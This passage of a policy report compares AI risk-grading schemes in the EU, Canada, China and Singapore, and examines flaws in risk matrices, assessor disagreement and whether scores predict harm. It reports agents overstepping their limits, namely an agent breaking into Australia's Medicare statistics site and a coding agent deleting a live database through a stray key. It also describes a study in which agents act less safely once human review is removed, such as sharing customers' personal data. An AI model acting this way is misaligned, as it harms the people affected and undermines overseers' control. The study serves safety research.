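Other laws use thresholds too, based on how many people use a service. The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The 2026 amendments put the Commission in charge of enforcing the AI Act for AI built into these services, citing their reach and their potential for "complex and large societal harms". California's AI Transparency Act applies to developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly visitors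 or users.

A threshold is easy to check, but it makes obligations jump at a point where risk rises only gradually. A platform with 46 million users has only about 5% more exposure than a similar one with 44 million.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

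| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Data, such as personal information | 55 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 |
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can take 15% off its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

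| Score | Level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | I: little or no impact |
| 26–50% | II: moderate |
| 51–75% | III: high |
| 76–100% | IV: very high |

Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 points for safeguards, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points for safeguards, it would get no deduction and stay at Level III. SORA, by contrast, gives drone operators separate credit for each proven safeguard.

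Adding up the points can hide a severe danger. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero in the other areas would get 31%, which is only Level II. The data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions, although a wrong decision based on very little data can leave someone without an income.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But on questions about risks, a department can get a lower score by knowing less about its own system.

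The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps prioritize employment insurance claims list 30 points for risk, 29 for safeguards, and a final score of 30, which is Level I. The department probably used the maximums from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which were 126 for risk and 46 for safeguards. On that basis, the claims tool scored 24% for risk, and three more risk points would have moved it to Level II. It earned 63% of the safeguard points, too few to reduce its risk score.

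Level I required no peer review and no notice to claimants. The assessment describes one way to correct mistakes, in which officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. That is a useful safeguard, but people may not think to ask if nobody has told them that software helps set priorities.

The number of people affected appears to have little effect on the score. None of the six risk areas specifically covers it, though the Secretariat suggests that departments review an assessment more often if the system affects many clients.

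### China's five levels

China released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 15, 2025. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) describes it as introducing "graded approaches to different levels of risk". The framework grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

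Of the four governments, only China makes scale a main criterion for grading any AI system. If a program that marks exams spread from one school to the whole country, its Chinese grade could rise, but its EU class would stay the same because marking exams is a listed use at any scale.

The levels don't create legal duties by themselves. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a technical document from a national standards committee and says it is still "exploring risk grading methods".

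### Singapore's factors for AI agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organizations that use AI agents. It separates factors that affect how bad the harm could be from those that affect how likely it is.

| Factor | Affects | Risk is higher if |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | The task leaves little room for error, as with payments |
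| Sensitive data | Impact | The agent can reach personal or confidential data |
| External systems | Impact | The agent can reach systems outside the organization |
| Scope of actions | Impact | The agent can change data as well as read it |
| Reversibility | Impact | People can't easily undo what the agent does |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent plans its own steps instead of following a set procedure |
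| Task complexity | Likelihood | The task has many steps or needs difficult judgments |

An organization can use these factors both to assess an agent and to make it safer. For instance, if an agent only needs to read a database, the organization can remove its permission to change anything.

The assessment's accuracy depends on how well the organization knows what the agent can reach. An assessor might have rated PocketOS's coding agent as limited in scope, overlooking the stray access key that let it delete the live database. A good assessment would have had to include every key the agent could find.

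### Which features the governments count

| Feature | EU | Canada | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Through product-safety laws | Only through effects such as harm to health | Only through the application | Only through the domain and use |
| Mobility | Through laws on vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Not a separate factor | Not a separate factor | Not a separate factor |
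| Deployment scale | When choosing uses to list, and for general-purpose models | Mainly in how often departments review | A main criterion | Not a separate factor |
| Real-time operation | Mainly for live biometric identification | Not a separate factor | Not a separate factor | Not a separate factor |
| Traceability and maintainability | Required for high-risk systems, but don't affect the class | Audit trails earn safeguard points | Not a separate factor | Not among the factors |

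Reversibility gets more attention than most of these features. Canada and Singapore both rate it directly, and the EU considers it when adding a use to its list. In the OECD framework, breadth of deployment corresponds to deployment scale, and levels of autonomy are relevant to real-time operation because they describe when a person can step in.

### Should governments grade uses, properties or capabilities?

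The case for grading by use is that the same software can do very different amounts of harm depending on how it is used. The Arkansas program that miscalculated disabled people's care hours was simple, and a test of its capabilities would have revealed little danger. A list of uses also gives companies some certainty, because they can usually tell before they start work whether they are building a hiring program.

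Lists of uses work less well for grading general-purpose systems. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics site was researching medical spending, which isn't one of the EU's listed uses. It was dangerous because of what it could access and how freely it could act.

Grading by properties such as autonomy and access would have come closer to identifying that danger. It also covers uses nobody has thought of and points to specific remedies. But properties are harder to define in law than uses. Two honest assessors can disagree about whether an agent has medium or high autonomy, and the level can change when a user connects a new tool.

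Governments can grade a model's capabilities before anyone has decided how to use it. This matters most when a developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. Grading models also lets regulators focus on a few developers instead of millions of deployments. The British hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much more dangerous a new model can make an otherwise similar deployment.

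Capability is difficult to measure, so the EU starts with the amount of computation used in training. This is a weak substitute, since better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. It also doesn't reflect how the model will be deployed, such as whether a robot will work behind a fence or in someone's kitchen.

The EU combines two of these approaches. The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament briefing. This covers more dangers than either approach would alone, but regulators still depend heavily on what developers tell them. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to develop its own ways to check the computation figures and test results that developers report.

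## Do risk scores agree with each other and with the harm that follows?

Risk scores often disagree with each other, and no published study appears to have tested whether those made for AI predict harm. The best evidence comes from computer security, where scoring has a longer history. In one test, the 5% of software flaws with the highest severity scores included only 5 of the 40 that the US government later listed as exploited by attackers.

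### When a matrix ranks the smaller risk higher

A risk matrix is a table that combines ratings for likelihood and severity into a priority such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these tables can give the smaller of two risks the higher priority.

Suppose a company rates a fault's likelihood as high if its chance is at least 50% a year, and its severity as high if it would cost at least $500,000. The company then rates the overall risk as low if both ratings are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are high.

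| Fault | Chance in a year | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $450,000 | Low | $202,500 |
| B | 5% | $850,000 | Medium | $42,500 |
| C | 85% | $50,000 | Medium | $42,500 |

The company would deal with B and C first, although A's expected loss is nearly five times as large. In these invented figures, costlier faults are rarer, and the chance and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.9 in each row. For any faults that fit this pattern, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the company would do better to choose at random.

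Real hazards often follow a similar pattern, because safety work makes the most serious ones rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) examined whether Cox's problem appears in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The worst infections were much rarer, but the matrix still correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones. It made mistakes only when the researchers added hypothetical infections to fill gaps in the data.

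The width of the classes caused more trouble in practice. Calculated risks within the "low" class differed by a factor of 1,000, so the rating didn't help choose between them. Cox found that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

### Why ranks should not be added

Most of the AI scoring systems use ordinal scales, which rank levels without measuring the distance between them. Any numbers that preserve the order are equally valid labels, but the choice of numbers can change which system has the higher average. This can happen, for example, if system X has the lowest rating for autonomy and the highest for irreversibility, while system Y has the middle rating for both.

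| Labels for the three levels | Average for X | Average for Y | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 10 | 5.5 | 2 | X |
| 1, 9, 10 | 5.5 | 9 | Y |

X has the highest single rating whichever labels an assessor uses. ARC bases its tiers on the highest rating, so it avoids this problem, but it still treats a 3 for data sensitivity as equal in seriousness to a 3 for reversibility.

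OWASP's AIVSS adds up ten ranked factors. Ranks show only order, and adding them is only valid if equal steps represent equal amounts, as they do on an interval scale such as degrees Celsius. As a result, gaining long-term memory counts as adding as much danger as gaining control of industrial machinery. OWASP deserves credit for raising this issue in a section headed "Important Statistical Caveat: Ordinal vs. Interval Scales", but the formula still adds the ranks and gives a score to one decimal place.

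Adding ranks makes sense if each step multiplies the risk by the same amount, as in SORA's population bands, because the ranks then work like logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ranks with measured quantities and probability distributions. That would be better where data exist. For a new household robot, engineers would have to guess the probabilities, though giving a wide range would at least show how uncertain they were.

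### Do assessors agree?

People often disagree on ratings even when they use the same scale. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2023) asked 196 users of CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, to score some common types of flaw. They disagreed about basic points, such as whether an attack needs a user's help and whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of these people changed their severity ratings.

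Problems with the CVSS categories explained more of the errors than inexperience did. Organizations usually involve about ten people in an evaluation, which may even out some of the differences in scores. But 30% of those surveyed had never read the CVSS documentation.

AIVSS builds on CVSS, so it is subject to the same disagreements, and assessors must also make ten more judgments. In the earlier example with a final score of 8.7, if a second assessor rated the agent half a point higher on just two factors, the score would rise to 9.1 and the weakness would be rated critical instead of high.

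*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that their typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply on the chance of a catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

Legal classes can be just as hard to assign. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organization appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems under drafts of the EU's AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but couldn't decide about the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The systems came from a government-backed collection of AI uses, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which had grown to 641 systems by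 September 2024.

The appliedAI Institute's newer *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* assesses 628 German startups under the final Act. Five language models assigned each product a risk class by vote, and two people then checked the result. They still couldn't classify 69 startups, or 11%, often because the class depended on how customers would use the product. For example, software that predicts when a machine will need repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, because the turbine is part of the power supply.

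The two studies covered different systems and used different methods, so the fall from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the final law is clearer. The reviewers also saw the models' answers before giving their own, which may have influenced them. They overruled the models for 58 startups, and in 49 of those cases the models had rated a low-risk company as high-risk.

About 25% of the startups that could be classified were high-risk, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the study classified each startup by its riskiest product.

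Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how ordinary employees apply the Act. They built an online questionnaire and gave it to 78 people at a large international company. Of the 67 who used it alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. The hardest question was whether another EU product law required an outside inspection. People also struggled with the term "safety component", which has a different meaning in the EU's machinery law. The study didn't measure how often people reached the right answer.

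The Commission took comments on its draft guidelines until June 23, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). The examples in the guidelines may reduce the confusion, since Schnitzer and colleagues found that examples were among the aids people used most.

### Different scores for the same danger

Scoring systems can disagree even when everyone applies them correctly. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares four systems that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) report that only 5 of 600 flaws were in the top 100 of all four. Four random lists would have shared about 0.5 flaws, so the systems agreed more than chance would predict, but not enough to be interchangeable.

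Hellsten and colleagues applied four scoring systems to a model of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. They also found that the scores disagreed strongly, and concluded that the choice of system could change which flaws engineers fix first. Half of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which owns one of the four systems.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable because the systems measure different things. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it within 30 days. A severe flaw in an obscure program can score high on CVSS and low on EPSS.

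The AI scoring systems differ in the same way. An agent that reads patients' medical records is high risk under ARC because the data are sensitive, but reading the records scores zero under the insurance proposal because it changes nothing. A company could therefore choose the system that makes its product look safest, unless a regulator or customer specified one.

### Do scores predict harm?

To test whether a score predicts harm, researchers would need to score many AI deployments before use, then record how much people used each one and how much harm it did. No published study appears to have done this using incident databases or insurance claims. Even the insurance proposal's test used failed coding runs instead of claims.

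Several studies use incident records, but for purposes other than testing risk scores against harm. *RiskNet* (2026) describes a collection of AI incidents labeled with the AI Act's risk levels. The labels were applied after the incidents, so they can't show whether the risk levels would have predicted the harm. Muhammad and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to build CORTEX, so testing its scores on the same incidents would be circular. The AI Act's levels are based on an abstract assessment by legislators, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

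The closest test is *Whose Risks Count?*, which matched 1,901 incidents to companies' official US filings. In half the cases, the company didn't disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies only have to disclose what matters to investors, so these results don't measure how well they understood the risks. They do show that a list of risks written for one audience can leave out most of the harm to another.

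Researchers can test security scores more directly because the US government keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores that flaws had 30 days after publication. They took the top 5% of flaws under each scoring system, then counted how many of the flaws added to the government's list in the next 180 days were among them.

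| Flaws published | Later exploited | In the top 5% by CVSS | In the top 5% by EPSS | Expected from a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

Both systems did better than chance, but in the larger group they missed 21 of the 40 flaws between them. EPSS did clearly better in 2025, but the 2026 group is too small to show which system was better. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reports worse results for EPSS. Fewer than 20% of exploited flaws had ever scored above 50% beforehand, and 22% had no score at all.

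CVSS did badly partly because too many flaws shared the same score. In 2025, flaws tied at 9.8 took 1,678 of the 1,919 places in its top 5%, and the researchers filled those places by publication date. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the total from 5 to 9. AI scores may have the same problem, because most published examples for AIVSS and ARC rank near the top.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CVSS, because the organization that maintains it says it measures severity, not risk. Many companies use it to set priorities anyway. EPSS also had an advantage because it was trained on records of past attacks. Nobody can yet build an equivalent for AI deployments, because there is no large public record of what happened to each one. Mengesha and colleagues consider even the existing incident counts a lower bound for most kinds of harm, because many incidents go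 unreported.

### How risky are agents in everyday use?

The largest study of AI agents in use measures what they do but doesn't track the consequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions, such as running code or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and from 1 to 10 for risk, where a risk of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then averaged the ratings within groups of similar actions.

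| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most actions were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of all actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. That share was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for the simplest ones.

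These figures are reassuring about the typical action, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic also assessed each action separately, so it could have missed danger that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might read a password in one step and use it to delete a database in a later one.

Nobody checked the ratings against actual losses, and Claude was judging the work of Claude models. Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions were real, and it suspects many of the apparent thefts were tests. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions, so we can learn little from the results about robots or hospitals.

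### Do agents adjust to a more dangerous deployment?

A risk score can account for an agent's oversight and scale, but it usually treats the agent's behavior as fixed. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the AURA scoring system, tested whether agents behave differently when these conditions change.

The researchers started with 157 recorded tasks in which an agent could do harm by accident, and used AI models to rewrite them. Each rewrite changed one condition and kept the rest as similar as possible. The conditions included how many people the action would affect, how vulnerable those people were, how many others depended on the system, whether anyone could review the action first, and whether the action could be undone. A separate set of rewrites changed how harmful the action itself was. For example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight.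 The computer is editing video in one version and monitoring a patient in intensive care in another.

Shang and colleagues gave 1,249 such cases to 20 models. When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the leading models acted unsafely 5% to 7% of the time. When there was no safe way, and they should have stopped, asked or suggested something else, they acted unsafely 27% to 40% of the time. The rate for most models with downloadable weights was between 58% and 83%.

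In cases with no safe way to comply, unsafe actions were most common when the researchers had changed oversight (60% on average) or scale (57%), compared with 38% when they had made the action itself more harmful. Models may detect a harmful action more easily than a harmless-looking one that affects thousands of people.

The researchers also looked at cases in which a model had acted safely in the original task. After they removed the chance to review an action, 45 of 86 such cases (52%) became unsafe. After they increased the scale, 14 of 78 (18%) did. In one case, models did not share customers' personal data outside the company at first, but did so once the user had approved the sharing in advance and was no longer available.

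Removing a human check can therefore increase expected harm in two ways. A person no longer catches the agent's mistakes, and the agent may make more of them. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of tasks and a reviewer catches 90% of them, so 1 task in 1,000 causes harm. Without the reviewer, 10 tasks in 1,000 would cause harm if the agent behaved the same, and 20 would if its error rate doubled.

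The test measured only the agent's next decision, not a whole task. Other AI models judged whether that decision was safe, and they agreed with people in 79% of the cases the researchers checked. Many of the tested models were older than today's best, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### Features that matter only in combination

Shang and colleagues changed one condition at a time, but some features, such as a large deployment and a shared fault, are dangerous mainly in combination. In the earlier example, a repair crew can rescue 20 robots a day. A simple score might add one point for a large fleet and one for a fault that stops every robot at once.

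| Fleet | Score | Robots stopped on a bad day | Robots left stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots, independent faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 robots, independent faults | 1 | A handful | 0 |
| 10 robots, one shared fault | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 robots, one shared fault | 2 | 1,000 | 980 |

The score rises steadily, but the crew fails only in the last case. Giving scale more points wouldn't help, because that would also raise the score of the large fleet with independent faults, which the crew can handle.

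Multiplying doesn't completely solve the problem either, because the expected-harm formula gives only an average. A lookup table can treat a combination as a special case, as the military standard does for severity and control. The table would need a separate row for copies that share software, a cloud service or a help desk. It would also become unwieldy with many features, since ten features with three levels each have 59,049 combinations.

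### The case for rough scores

Defenders of risk scores reply that a score is only meant to pick out cases for closer review. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but values them for focusing attention on the highest priorities and for starting discussions, which can be more useful than the rating itself. Vatanpour and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the matrix, as long as people don't base decisions on it alone. In the survey of CVSS users, 85% considered the scale inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

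The alternative to a rough score is often an expert's unaided judgment, which may be worse. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that crude formulas, some of which gave every factor equal weight, often predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than experts did. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. A formula gives the same result for the same facts every time, whereas people get tired or give too much weight to a vivid detail.

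Dawes's formulas worked well even with crude weights, which is a strong reply to the complaint about adding ranks. But they used factors known to be related to the outcome, and researchers could check the predictions against what happened. Nobody has checked AI deployment scores against the harm that followed. Crude addition also works best when each factor pushes the risk in the same direction regardless of the other factors, and when combinations of factors matter little.

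An open rule is also much easier to correct than an expert's private judgment, because outsiders can find its mistakes. For example, anyone can see that AIVSS's formula caps the scores of weaknesses with strong safeguards, and argue for a change.

A score used to sort cases for review must still rank the dangerous ones near the top. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, but a dangerous system with a low score may never be reviewed. A security team that reviewed only the top 5% of flaws by CVSS in 2025 would have missed 35 of the 40 that attackers went on to exploit. An organization can reduce this danger by also reviewing a random sample of its low-scoring systems to see how often serious risks receive low scores.
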